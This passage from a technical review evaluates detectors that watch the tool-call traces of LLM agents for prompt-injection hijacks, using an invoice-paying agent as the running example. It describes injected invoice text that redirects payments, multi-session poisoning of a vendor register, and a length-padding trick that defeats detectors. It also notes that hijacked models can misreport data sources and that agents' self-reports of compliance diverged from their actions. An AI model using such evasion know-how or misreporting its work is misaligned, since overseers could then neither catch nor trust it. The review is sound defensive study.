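The perfect scores are less convincing than they look because a detector could score well partly by learning to tell the data sources apart. All the harmless sessions came from one collection, which covers simulated household tasks, science experiments and online shopping, while the abnormal ones came from other sources. Zhang and colleagues correctly argue that using independent sources prevents them from tailoring the training to the test, but a stronger test would also include harmless sessions from the benchmarks that supplied the attacks.

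More seriously for the invoice agent, Skynet's recall on ATBench dropped for indirect prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues explain that these sessions are among those that look most like harmless work, and recommend adding content checks. Skynet is at least fast enough to act during a session, since it can rescore the session after each step in about a tenth of a second or less on average.

### Learning without examples of attacks

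A baseline in the strict sense is built only from harmless activity. A detector that depends on examples of attacks has the same weakness as signatures, because somebody has to think of the attack, or a similar one, in advance.

TrajAD, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), is a detector but not a baseline, because it is trained on errors as well as good behaviour. The researchers built a dataset of 63,484 traces, half of them good and half containing a constructed error. They trained a small language model on 90% of the traces and kept the rest for testing. To make an error, they altered one step of a good trace and had a language model continue from there. In the resulting traces, the agent might fail its task, waste steps, or carry on when the task was impossible or already complete. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic error-type label in 96.2% of 500 samples.

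Because its training data marks the faulty step, TrajAD can report where a session went wrong, and the agent can retry from the point before it. A baseline trained only on good traces has no such labels to learn from. But the labelled faults are errors in procedure, and a hijack need not resemble any of them, as when the invoice agent pays a thief promptly and without wasted steps.

Other systems, such as Skynet, fall between the two approaches. Skynet trains on harmless sessions and on altered copies that each break one regularity. An altered copy may give an agent work outside its role, take a result from an unusual source, remove a hand-off between agents, or extend a series of retries. Without these copies, the false-positive rate rose by about half, to more than 1%, while recall fell only modestly. The copies mostly help the model draw a tighter boundary around harmless behaviour.

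Zhang and colleagues never include real attacks in training, but they chose the four regularities partly because known kinds of attack and failure break them. The design therefore still relies on knowledge of those attacks and failures. An attack that breaks none of the four regularities would be detected only if it stood out in some other way.

Trajectory Guard's network learns from good sessions, but its alarm threshold depends on constructed errors. Advani chose the threshold with the best F1 on a validation set containing GPT-5's errors. A company could instead set the threshold from harmless sessions, as Skynet does, but the published results would no longer apply.

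| System | Training data | Constructed errors |
|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | Harmless traces | None |
| Praetor | Harmless traces | None |
| Skynet | Harmless traces | Altered copies used in training |
| Trajectory Guard | Harmless traces | Used to set the threshold |
| TrajAD | Harmless and faulty traces | Half of the training data |

### Where the account number came from

Baselines of action counts and action order don't detect a changed bank account, the hardest case to catch with the invoice agent, but tracking where the account number came from can. The agent normally copies the number from the vendor look-up, but in the fraud it copies it from the invoice.

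| | Ordinary payment | Supplier really changes bank | Fraud through hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of calls | Usual | Usual | Usual |
| Account | Known | New | New |
| Source of the account | Vendor register | Vendor register | Invoice |

Checking where the agent got the account number can separate fraud from a real change of bank, which flagging every new account can't do. This requires staff to enter confirmed changes in the vendor register, so that the agent gets the new number through its usual look-up. If the agent took the account number from the register in all of 10,000 recorded sessions, the $3/n$ rule puts the true rate of any other source below about 0.03%. An account number copied from an invoice would then be a strong reason to stop the payment.

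Sequeira and colleagues built Agent-Sentry around this kind of information. For each argument of a tool call, it records

$$(a_k, v_k, s_k, d_k),$$

where $a_k$ is the argument's name, $v_k$ its value, $s_k$ its source, and $d_k$ whether the agent copied, derived or generated it. In the fraudulent payment, $a_k$ is the account field, $v_k$ is the attacker's number, $s_k$ is the call that read the invoice, and $d_k$ indicates an exact copy. In an honest payment, $s_k$ is the vendor look-up. The system also classes every tool that retrieves data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether outsiders can influence what it returns. The vendor register would be trusted and the accounts inbox untrusted.

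Agent-Sentry checks an action before it takes effect. A classifier compares the order of calls and the sources of the arguments with earlier patterns, then allows the action, blocks it or treats it as ambiguous. An ambiguous action can go ahead if its sensitive values are on a list of known values and come from trusted sources. A language model decides the remaining cases by comparing the action with the user's request.

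The system is only partly a baseline, although Sequeira and colleagues describe it as learning from legitimate executions. One version of the classifier uses hand-written rules, including some for malicious patterns. The other uses XGBoost, which ordinarily learns from labelled examples of each class.

In the simulated environments AgentDojo and AgentDyn, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of harmless executions, so it stopped about one harmless execution in 20. On a larger benchmark that the researchers built, it blocked over 96% of attacks and preserved up to 96.4% of legitimate work. These figures are for the whole system, including the language model, so they don't isolate the value of the learned patterns.

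The larger benchmark also includes requests where users state the sensitive values themselves, so the agent doesn't have to find them in outside content. This probably makes the right source easier to identify. The invoice agent takes suppliers' names and amounts from documents sent by strangers, so the original environments are a better guide to how it would perform.

Agent-Sentry relies on extra instructions that tell the agent's model to report the source of every argument in added fields, which the software removes before running the tool. A hijacked model could report the wrong source, and Sequeira and colleagues accept that these reports are not fully trustworthy on their own. Ordinary software can check the reported source of an account number by searching for the number in the register's output. This is harder for a value the agent calculated, such as the total of five invoices.

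A data-flow baseline does not flag an attacker's account number that comes from the usual source, as happens when an intruder has altered the vendor register or controls the server that answers the look-up. The method also fails if the agent has always copied account numbers from invoices, as it might at a company without a vendor register. Honest and fraudulent account numbers then both come from invoices, and the company has to ask the supplier which number is right.

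An attacker can also influence the agent's choice without supplying the account number. Suppose a dishonest supplier is already in the register. The attacker forges an invoice in the paper supplier's name and hides in it an instruction to look up the dishonest supplier instead. The agent still takes the supplier's name from the invoice and the account number from the register, as in an honest session. Checking that the agent pays the supplier named at the top of the invoice would catch this, but somebody has to think of adding that check.

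Some attacks span more than one session. Hidden text might make the agent tell the accounts clerk, in its usual confirmation, that the paper supplier has changed banks. The payment in that session still goes to the correct account. But if the clerk updates the register without calling the supplier, the following month the agent will take the attacker's account number from the register, a trusted source, and the trace of that session will contain nothing unusual.

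## How detectors fare when attacks are rare and tools are new

The fourth premise is that alarms are right often enough for people to act on them. Recall and false-positive rates aren't enough to test this, because the share of correct alarms also depends on how many sessions are compromised. Probably few are, yet most published tests include many attacks. These tests also tend to use tools the detector has already encountered.

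### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a share $\pi$ of all sessions is compromised, and a detector has recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$. True alarms then make up $\pi R$ of all sessions and false alarms make up $(1-\pi)F$, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

The same relation is easier to use as odds:

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{R}{F}.$$

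If 2% of sessions are compromised, there are 49 harmless sessions for every compromised one. The detector must therefore be 49 times as likely to flag a compromised session as a harmless one for half its alarms to be right. If 0.1% are compromised, it must be 999 times as likely.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this arithmetic to computer security. He imagined a site with a few dozen computers that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If the detector judges records in groups of ten, two groups in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. If it caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless groups, two thirds of its alarms would be correct. With a recall of 70%, 58% would still be correct, so recall matters surprisingly little. But if it wrongly flagged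 one in 1,000 harmless groups, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

Axelsson's rates apply to small groups of records, so his limit of one in 100,000 does not apply directly to whole sessions. For example, if a detector scores each tool call separately and wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls, with independent errors, it will flag about 4% of harmless invoice sessions with four calls and 33% of harmless coding sessions with 40.

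The precision a detector needs depends on what people do when it raises an alarm. If checking an alarm costs $c$ and catching a real hijack saves $L$, checking pays when precision exceeds $c/L$. For example, if a call to the paper supplier takes ten euros' worth of the clerk's time and can stop a fraudulent payment of 1,240 euros, one correct alarm in 124 would cover the cost of the calls. Stopping the agent at every alarm is more expensive, so it needs a much higher precision.

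This assumes that the clerk makes the hundredth call as carefully as the first, which Axelsson doubted. He found no experiments on the question in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would stop trusting a device long before half its alarms were false.

The number of false alarms also depends on how many sessions there are. The invoice agent runs about 1,300 sessions a month, so a false-positive rate of 1% means 13 false alarms a month, which a clerk can handle. Uber records 200,000 sessions a day, so even Skynet's published rate of 0.89%, one of the lowest for any agent detector, would produce about 1,780 false alarms a day. Checking them at ten minutes each would take nearly 300 hours.

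### What published tests leave out

Abbasi and colleagues examined the test designs of the eleven studies they found. In the test sets that contained both harmless and abnormal sessions, attacks or anomalies made up between 16.5% and 86.3% of the samples. No study varied that share. Only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a particular alarm threshold. Six did not test on data from a second source, and the other five did so only partially, for example with anomalies from elsewhere but no harmless sessions.

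The precision figures in such studies are therefore poor guides to everyday use. The table below applies the formula to rates reported in several studies or derived from their figures. It assumes these rates would hold outside the laboratory.

| System and test | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet, ATBench attacks | 82.7% | 0.89% | 65% | 8.5% |
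| TraceAegis, clinic agent | 96.3% | about 3% | 40% | 3.1% |
| Agent-Sentry, simulated environments | 94.3% | 4.9% | 28% | 1.9% |
| Trajectory Guard, altered sessions | 91% | about 5% | 27% | 1.8% |
| TraceAegis, purchasing agent | 93.3% | about 7% | 21% | 1.3% |

Skynet's low false-positive rate puts it far ahead of the other four detectors. However, it has the lowest recall of the five, and its harmless sessions came from a different source than the attacks.

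Nobody knows which column is closer to reality. Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be a small but unknown share of sessions. They tested prevalences from 1% to 10%, but the lower limit was set by the size of their test data, not by evidence about real attacks. For a company like Uber, where prompt injection is rare, 2% is probably far too high.

### A combined detector at 2% prevalence

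Abbasi and colleagues also built their own detectors. Their main test set, AgentDrift, contains 12,536 synthetic traces that the language model Llama 3.3 70B generated for agents in five domains: email, banking, web, coding and medicine. Attackers hijack the agent in 5,536 of the traces. Another 4,000 are ordinary harmless sessions, and 1,500 are "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. In the remaining 1,500, an attack fails.

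The simplest detector uses ten measurements of behaviour, such as the number of calls, the variety of tools and the length of the results. The combined detector adds a count for each tool. Both are logistic regressions, which multiply each measurement by a weight and add up the products. A small neural network uses the sequence of tools and the ten measurements. A text detector uses the words in every step, including injected text. The researchers set each detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, then kept it fixed.

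| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | Alarms per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Sequence network | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| Text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | 15 |

An AUROC of 0.879 means that the combined detector scores a random attack above a random harmless session about 88% of the time. AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, but precision, the share of alarms that are correct, does. About half the sessions in the test set are attacks, which gives the detector a precision of about 80%. At 2% prevalence, 20 of every 1,000 sessions are hijacked. With the same threshold, the detector raises about 203 alarms, 15 of them true, and misses the other five hijacks. That is 12.2 false alarms for every true one. At 0.1% prevalence, only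 one alarm in 250 would be correct.

The sequence network is more practical, because a team could check all 58 of the network's alarms and find about 14 hijacks. At 0.1% prevalence, though, the share of alarms that are real hijacks would again be much lower.

The text detector's score is too high to be credible, because the generator evidently used different templates for different kinds of session, and the detector could tell them apart by their wording. The word it weighted most heavily as a sign of a harmless session was "2026", which appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless training traces and under 5% of hijacked ones. Removing digits, names and similar details made almost no difference to the score, because many other words also identified the template.

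The difficulty of the harmless sessions affects precision as much as the number of attacks does. The combined detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives. When 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. The 7.6% figure assumes that 27% are hard. For the invoice agent, this share would change over the year. Nearly every session is easy in most months, but many harmless sessions look strange at year end, so precision measured in spring would be too high an estimate for December.

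The detector also flagged 21.8% of failed attacks. Abbasi and colleagues score these separately, which seems sensible because they are false alarms in that the agent did nothing harmful, but a security team would probably still want to know about the attempt.

### When the tools are new

In these tests the detectors had seen every tool before, which may not be true when a company connects its agent to a new MCP server. To measure the effect of lower tool coverage, the researchers hid a growing share of the 103 tool names from the trained detectors and left everything else in the sessions unchanged.

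| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, none known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

As coverage fell, the best of the three detectors became the worst. The ranking changed somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage, so the more elaborate detectors would already have lost their advantage on an agent that makes about half its calls to new tools. With no known tools and 2% of sessions hijacked, the sequence network would flag so many harmless sessions that fewer than 3% of its alarms could be correct, even if it caught every hijack.

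The combined detector's formula shows what goes wrong. It gives each session the score

$$g = w_A \cdot z_A + w_B \cdot z_B + b,$$

where $z_A$ contains the standardised tool counts, $z_B$ contains the behavioural measurements, $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the learned weights, and $b$ is a constant. If every tool is new, all the counts are zero, and the first term is the same for every session whatever the agent does. This never happened in training. When Abbasi and colleagues trained on four domains and tested on the fifth, that term came to between 1.65 and 1.90. Compared with a session that has an average mix of tools, this multiplies the detector's estimated odds of an attack by five to seven. Harmless and hijacked sessions move up together, which produces more alarms without separating the two groups any better.

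The sequence network has a similar flaw. It represents every unfamiliar tool with a single "unknown" marker, but no training session contained that marker, so the network never learned how to interpret it. The researchers fixed this by replacing each tool name with the marker 20% of the time during training, a technique called dropout. The detector then stopped treating missing information as a sign of attack, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% at every level of coverage. AUROC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794 because the detector had less information.

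Dropout suits a detector that learns from both attacks and harmless sessions, but a strict baseline is designed to treat unfamiliar tools as unusual. Training it to ignore new tools would remove one of its most useful signals. Without that training, it would produce a burst of alarms whenever the company adds a server.

New tools were only one reason for the bad thresholds. Abbasi and colleagues also built a detector on text embeddings, which treat an unfamiliar tool's name like any other text. It still ranked sessions well in a new domain, with an AUROC above 0.90. But its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three domains, and in banking its recall fell to 34.5%. Resetting thresholds on 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain cut the combined detector's false alarms, but the sequence network then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks.

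### From one benchmark to another

A harder test is whether a detector trained on one benchmark works on another. For this test, Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 hijacked and 392 harmless sessions recorded in AgentDojo's simulated environments. Only seven of AgentDojo's 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift.

Every detector trained on AgentDrift had an AUROC between 0.473 and 0.520, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The combined detector flagged 22.4% of the harmless sessions and 22.5% of the hijacked ones.

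The same kinds of detector can detect the attacks in AgentDojo when trained on part of it. Tested on other user tasks there, their AUROC ranged from 0.741 for behaviour only to 0.996 for text. But the text detector had mostly learned to recognise the benchmark's injections. Five fixed phrases occur in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones, and a plain search for them, which is in effect a signature, scores 0.998, higher than the text detector.

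*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (May 2026) shows another way a test can overstate a detector's accuracy. Its main dataset, from the RAS-Eval benchmark, has 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions across 80 tasks. One set of detectors used only metadata (the tool's name, a code computed from the arguments, and the length of the response). Their AUROC was 0.898 when sessions were split randomly into training and test sets, but fell to 0.640 when no task appeared in both. The detectors had partly learned which tools belong to which task, which helped in the random split because some tasks contained more attacks than others. Abbasi and colleagues saw no such loss on unseen tasks, probably because all tasks in an AgentDrift domain share the same tools.

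Reading the contents of calls helped much more than a better algorithm did. With numerical summaries of the arguments and responses, the best detector for RAS-Eval reached an AUROC of 0.975 on unseen tasks, with a recall of 92.7% and a false-positive rate of 7.1%. At 2% prevalence, its precision would still be only 21%. On ATBench, which has shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best detector reached an AUROC of 0.784. It caught 61.3% of attacks and flagged 21.1% of harmless sessions, which would give a precision of about 6% at the same prevalence.

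A neural network in the same study caught 86.9% of the RAS-Eval attacks that changed both the arguments and the responses, but only 36.8% of those that changed the arguments alone. This result bears directly on the invoice agent, though the 36.8% is a rough figure because it comes from only 57 sessions. A low rate is unsurprising, since swapping one file path or account number for another changes the numerical summary of a call very little.

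### A monitor that judges each action

One detector in the Abbasi study, AlignmentCheck, did transfer. Meta released it as part of its LlamaFirewall security software. It is a task-based judge: a language model reads the user's request and each step the agent has taken, then decides whether the newest step serves an aim that didn't come from the user. It needs no record of past behaviour. In this version it doesn't receive what the tools return, so it can't detect an attack just by recognising an injected phrase.

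On AgentDojo, the monitor's AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its alarms performed less well. The table uses the monitor's own rule, which flags a session if the judge flags any step.

| Judge and benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Llama, AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
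| Claude, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

The Claude version might be usable on AgentDojo, where its precision plausibly lies between 20% and 59%, but it did worse than the Llama version on AgentDrift. A company therefore couldn't tell from one benchmark how many false alarms to expect, even from a monitor that hadn't learned from either benchmark.

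The monitor was also better than the text detector at telling successful attacks from failed ones. The Claude version flagged 6.3% of the sessions in which an injection failed, and the Llama version flagged 21.2%. The text detector trained on AgentDojo flagged 30.8%, because it reacts to the injected words whether or not the agent obeys them.

These scores may be inflated. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind. A Llama 3.3 model generated AgentDrift, so its traces may be easier for the Llama judge to classify.

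### How much of this applies to a baseline

The trained detectors in both studies learned from labelled attacks, so none is strictly a baseline. The formula for precision still applies to any detector, and hard negatives are likely to be at least as troublesome for one that has never seen an attack. The failed transfer matters less for baselines, since there is no reason to expect a baseline of one agent to describe another. If anything, the gap between training elsewhere and training within AgentDojo supports learning from local data.

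*Content-Aware Attack Detection* came closer to testing a baseline. Some of its networks learned from harmless sessions only, then from labelled ones. With 5% or more of the labels available, this first stage gave no clear advantage over starting with labelled sessions. But the study never set an alarm from harmless sessions alone, so it doesn't show how a strict baseline would perform.

The data also limit the conclusions. AgentDrift is synthetic and comes from one generator, and its domains share no tools, so its test of new tools is unusually severe. When Abbasi and colleagues held out one AgentDojo environment at a time, adding tool counts to behavioural features didn't consistently make a detector worse. The AgentDojo runs are real agent sessions, but the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and GPT-4o accounts for 81% of the hijacked runs. Newer models resist many of these injections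 and may behave differently when hijacked.

The attackers in both benchmarks also took no account of the detectors. In AgentDrift, hijacked sessions tend to have shorter tool results, and the detectors rely on this, but an attacker who controls a document can make it longer. In one experiment, adding 1,200 characters to the injected result cut the combined detector's recall from 77.1% to 3.3% and the sequence network's to zero. The researchers changed only the recorded traces, so an agent might not have obeyed the longer injection. Still, a baseline that includes the length of results would be open to the same attack if the attacker could learn what length is normal.

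### False alarms that look like true ones

A defender with too many alarms can raise the threshold, which works if false alarms score lower than true ones. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, a study from October.

The researchers collected 510 alarms from four combinations of a safety monitor and a benchmark. The monitors were AgentDoG (in two versions), Granite Guardian and StepGuard, all models that judge whether behaviour is safe, not whether it is usual. Of these alarms, 239 were false, and the false share ranged from 39.4% for StepGuard to 57.9% for Granite Guardian. True and false alarms were mixed throughout the range of the monitors' scores (AUROC about 0.55), so a higher threshold would have discarded true alarms almost as readily as false ones.

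These shares leave out the harmless sessions that raised no alarm, so they aren't false-positive rates. They also depend on the benchmark. On a third benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, only 26% of Granite Guardian's alarms were false. These benchmarks contain many unsafe sessions by design, so a larger share of alarms would probably be false in ordinary work.

Yan and colleagues then built a second check for alarms. It starts with 40 sessions that people have confirmed as safe and learns to rank alarms by how likely they are to be false. The monitor did not flag those 40 sessions, so they differ from the safe sessions that cause false alarms. To compensate, the method adjusts them to resemble sessions near the monitor's decision boundary. It also combines the rankings of three models and refines the result using similarities among the alarms.

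| Order of review | False alarms in first 27 | False alarms in first 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's own score | 12 | 50 |
| Second opinion from a language model | 18 | 50 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 22.7 | 65 |

A random order would find about 13 and 49, so the improvement is modest. After a reviewer has checked the first 104 alarms, the share of true alarms among the remaining 406 is 57%, up only slightly from 53% at the start. The ranking also puts likely false alarms first, while a team that fears an active intruder might prefer to see likely true ones first. The table doesn't show how well the ranking identifies those. The language model in the comparison was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small and old by the standards of 2026, and a stronger one might do better.

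### Sommer and Paxson's objection

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained why anomaly detection was rarely used in practice despite a large research literature. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to its examples. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has examples only of ordinary activity and has to treat everything else as suspicious. This makes sense in a closed world, where the examples cover everything normal, but examples from a computer network do not.

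They also identified several practical problems. Mistakes are more serious than in other uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, while each false alarm takes an analyst's time and a missed attack can do great damage. Network traffic varies enormously even when nothing is wrong. An operator who learns that something is abnormal still has to work out what it means. And researchers lack realistic public data for testing their systems.

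Studies of agents support much of this, especially the last point, since detectors can nearly solve both AgentDrift and AgentDojo from words that have little to do with an agent's behaviour. Meaning is less of a problem than it was for network traffic, because a trace can include the user's request and the text the agent read.

Sommer and Paxson recommended a narrow scope for anomaly detection and didn't claim that it could never work. Slides from a Stanford course that cites their paper also suggest combining measurements over suitable intervals, processing alerts after the detector raises them, and giving analysts background information. For agents, this advice means monitoring those with narrow jobs, grouping their alarms, and checking each alarm a second way.

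The case for narrow agents has the best support, though most of the evidence is old. Axelsson compared published results with the false-alarm rate his example required. Two detectors based on statistics of users' behaviour produced false alarms at ten or more times that rate. Detectors that learned the system calls of nine individual Unix programs, mostly from live systems, came close to it. He warned that it was hard to generalise from one way of selecting data, but one would expect this contrast if regular behaviour makes alarms more reliable.

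The invented invoice agent illustrates how much regularity could help. About 0.1% of its harmless sessions contain a new sequence of three calls, which means 1.3 false alarms a month. If one session a month is hijacked and the detector has a recall of 80%, about 38% of alarms will be right, even though fewer than 0.1% of sessions are hijacked. There is no published false-positive rate for a real agent with such regular work. The trial of TraceAegis at a technology company, for instance, measured recall but not false alarms. A company can measure its own false-positive rate by running the detector silently for a few months, since nearly all the sessions will be harmless, but it would need staged attacks to measure recall.

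Grouping can mean handling related alarms together, such as 40 at year end that all concern the same rarely used account. This saves an analyst time but doesn't make the detector more accurate. Grouping can also mean waiting for a second signal before acting. Suppose two detectors each have the combined detector's recall and false-positive rate, and their errors are independent. If both must agree, precision at 2% rises from 7.6% to about 25%, while recall falls from 77% to 59%. In practice their errors won't be independent, because a harmless but unusual session tends to look strange by several measures at once. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies that specify how long to wait before responding to a signal, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes detection useless. For the invoice agent, waiting is a bad idea once a payment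 is about to leave.

A second check could achieve more if it uses different information. Suppose the 203 alarms from the combined detector go to the Claude version of AlignmentCheck. If the two make independent errors and AlignmentCheck performs as it did on AgentDojo, about 21 alarms remain and 66% of them are correct. If it performs as it did on AgentDrift, about 72 remain and only 19% are correct. Some gain is plausible, because the combined detector uses patterns of activity and AlignmentCheck uses the user's request, which gives them different weaknesses. But the harmless sessions that raise alarms include a high share of difficult ones, and in Yan and colleagues' test a second check by a small model hardly separated true alarms from false ones.

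## Keeping a baseline current while the agent changes

The fifth premise is that defenders can keep a baseline current without recording an attack as normal behaviour. A year after the company installs the invoice agent, it may have a newer model, an edited prompt and forty more suppliers. Each of these causes drift, a change in the agent's normal behaviour, which makes the old baseline inaccurate. A defender's options depend largely on whether anyone announces the change.

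### Where change comes from

| Source | Example for the invoice agent | Notice the defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The company moves to a newer model | A log entry, but often nothing if the provider updates a hosted model |
| Edited prompt | The agent now mails the clerk only about large invoices | A log entry, if the company keeps its prompts under version control |
| New tool | The company connects a currency converter | A log entry in the configuration |
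| Accumulated memory | The agent stores notes on how suppliers lay out their invoices | Usually none |
| New tasks | Staff start sending it travel expenses | Sometimes an announcement |
| Altered external server | The vendor look-up returns different fields | Usually none |

If no log entry records a change to the agent, the defender has to infer the change from the agent's behaviour, which is also the evidence used to detect attacks.

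Even when a model change is announced, the defender doesn't know how the agent's behaviour will change. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang and Hsu (2026) gave three open models the same persona, memory and rules, then ran 5,760 tests of whether the agents complied with policy in 12 regulated fields. Only some switches between models changed behaviour significantly. Every model's self-report indicated full compliance, so the differences appeared only in the agents' decisions under pressure.

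Providers can also update a hosted model without changing the name that customers' software uses to call it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a comparison in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a newer case in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

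Asking for a dated version of a model reduces this risk but may not remove it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o showed a strong effect in May but exactly zero effect in all eight June runs. The researchers attribute the change to a silent update and call it one documented case. A fault in the test could also explain the zeros, although the researchers checked that the procedure was identical.

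Tool servers change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in its sample by the latest version and withdrawn another 22.1%. The share of remote servers that were still valid fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks. A company can't follow these changes in the public registry, which records versions of a server's description, packages and addresses but not of its tool definitions (*Same Name, Different Server*, 2026).

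A server's version number may not reveal changes in its tools either. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same calls to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools changed behaviour while every recorded server version stayed the same. The changes were not necessarily hostile, but a defender who relied on version numbers would have missed all seven. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) reports that no one has yet measured how often a company should rescan live tools.

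An agent that keeps information between sessions changes even without an update. Richard and colleagues point out that it is not the same test object from one week to the next.

### Fixed, rolling and version-specific baselines

A fixed baseline comes from one recording period and never changes. Its advantage is that nothing an attacker does after the recording can alter it. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* suggests collecting two to four weeks of data, but warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous.

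A rolling baseline covers only the recent past. AWS recommends weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. A weekly window would be a mistake for the invoice agent because it would never contain the previous month-end check of the supplier register. The check would therefore look new every month.

A version-specific baseline covers one combination of model, prompt and tools, so the defender starts a new one when any of them changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict procedure for new model versions. The company suspends the agent, discards the old baseline and the recent sessions, builds a new baseline in a validation run, and reinstates the agent only if it passes. With the old baseline still in place, the monitor would compare the new model with the old one's behaviour and produce either false alarms or false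 confidence. The proposal is logical but disruptive, since invoices would pile up during every validation. It also doesn't address unannounced changes.

### How fast to update

Many rolling baselines use an exponentially weighted average, which gives recent days more weight than older ones. If $x_t$ is today's count and $B_{t-1}$ is yesterday's baseline, the new baseline is

$$B_t = (1-\lambda)\,B_{t-1} + \lambda\, x_t,$$

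where $\lambda$ is the update weight. With a weight of 0.1, the baseline moves a tenth of the way towards each new count.

Suppose the invoice agent normally makes 60 vendor look-ups a day, and the number starts to rise by two calls a day. Every day the growth adds 2 to the gap between the count and the baseline, while the update removes a tenth of the gap. After $t$ days the gap is

$$x_t - B_{t-1} = \frac{2}{0.1}\left(1 - 0.9^{\,t}\right).$$

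Suppose an agent starts at 60 look-ups a day and makes 2 more each day. The detector compares each day's count with a baseline, then moves the baseline 10% of the way towards that count. The gap between the count and the baseline is 13 look-ups after ten days and about 19 after thirty, and it levels off at 2/0.1 = 20. An alarm that requires a gap of more than 20 never goes off. After 100 days the agent makes 260 look-ups a day, and the detector still classifies each day as normal.

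A smaller weight would detect the rise, but it would also prolong the alarms after a legitimate change. The table assumes an alarm at any gap above 25 and ignores ordinary variation. The last column is for a company that acquires a competitor and needs 40 more look-ups a day from then on.

| Update weight | First alarm when use rises by 2 a day | Days of alarms after a single jump of 40 |
|---|---|---|
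| 0 (fixed baseline) | Day 13 | Every day |
| 0.02 | Day 15 | 24 |
| 0.05 | Day 20 | 10 |
| 0.1 | Never | 5 |

No weight does well in both columns, and the steady rise may be legitimate growth. A baseline that updates quickly would also absorb a gradual hostile change, so Marín and Chaudhary allow their system to tighten its thresholds automatically but never to loosen them.

### Finding the moment of change

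A change-point test adds up small deviations to find out when behaviour shifted. The classic version is CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which goes back to work by E. S. Page in 1954. It starts at zero and updates a running total each day:

$$S_t = \max\,(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k),$$

where $\mu$ is the normal count and $k$ an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a limit $h$. With $\mu = 60$, $k = 5$ and $h = 40$, the steady rise of two calls a day triggers an alarm on day 9, when no single count has exceeded 78. If normal counts are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, a false alarm comes about once in 335 days. A lower limit would shorten the delay and produce more false alarms.

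The defender can compare the approximate date with the change log, but the test doesn't identify the cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several possible causes, including changes in the incoming requests, the model, the tools and the rules on what the model refuses. It adds that, after an alarm, the defender may need to suspend guarantees based on the old data and rebuild them.

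Results with language models have been poor so far. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied such tests to conversations. In one replay, with thresholds that allowed false alarms in 5% of cases, the best configuration caught 6.7% of the changes, little better than chance. The researchers also developed detection rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. CUSUM caught six of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and one of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also flagged six and three, respectively, of the 12 stable conversations.

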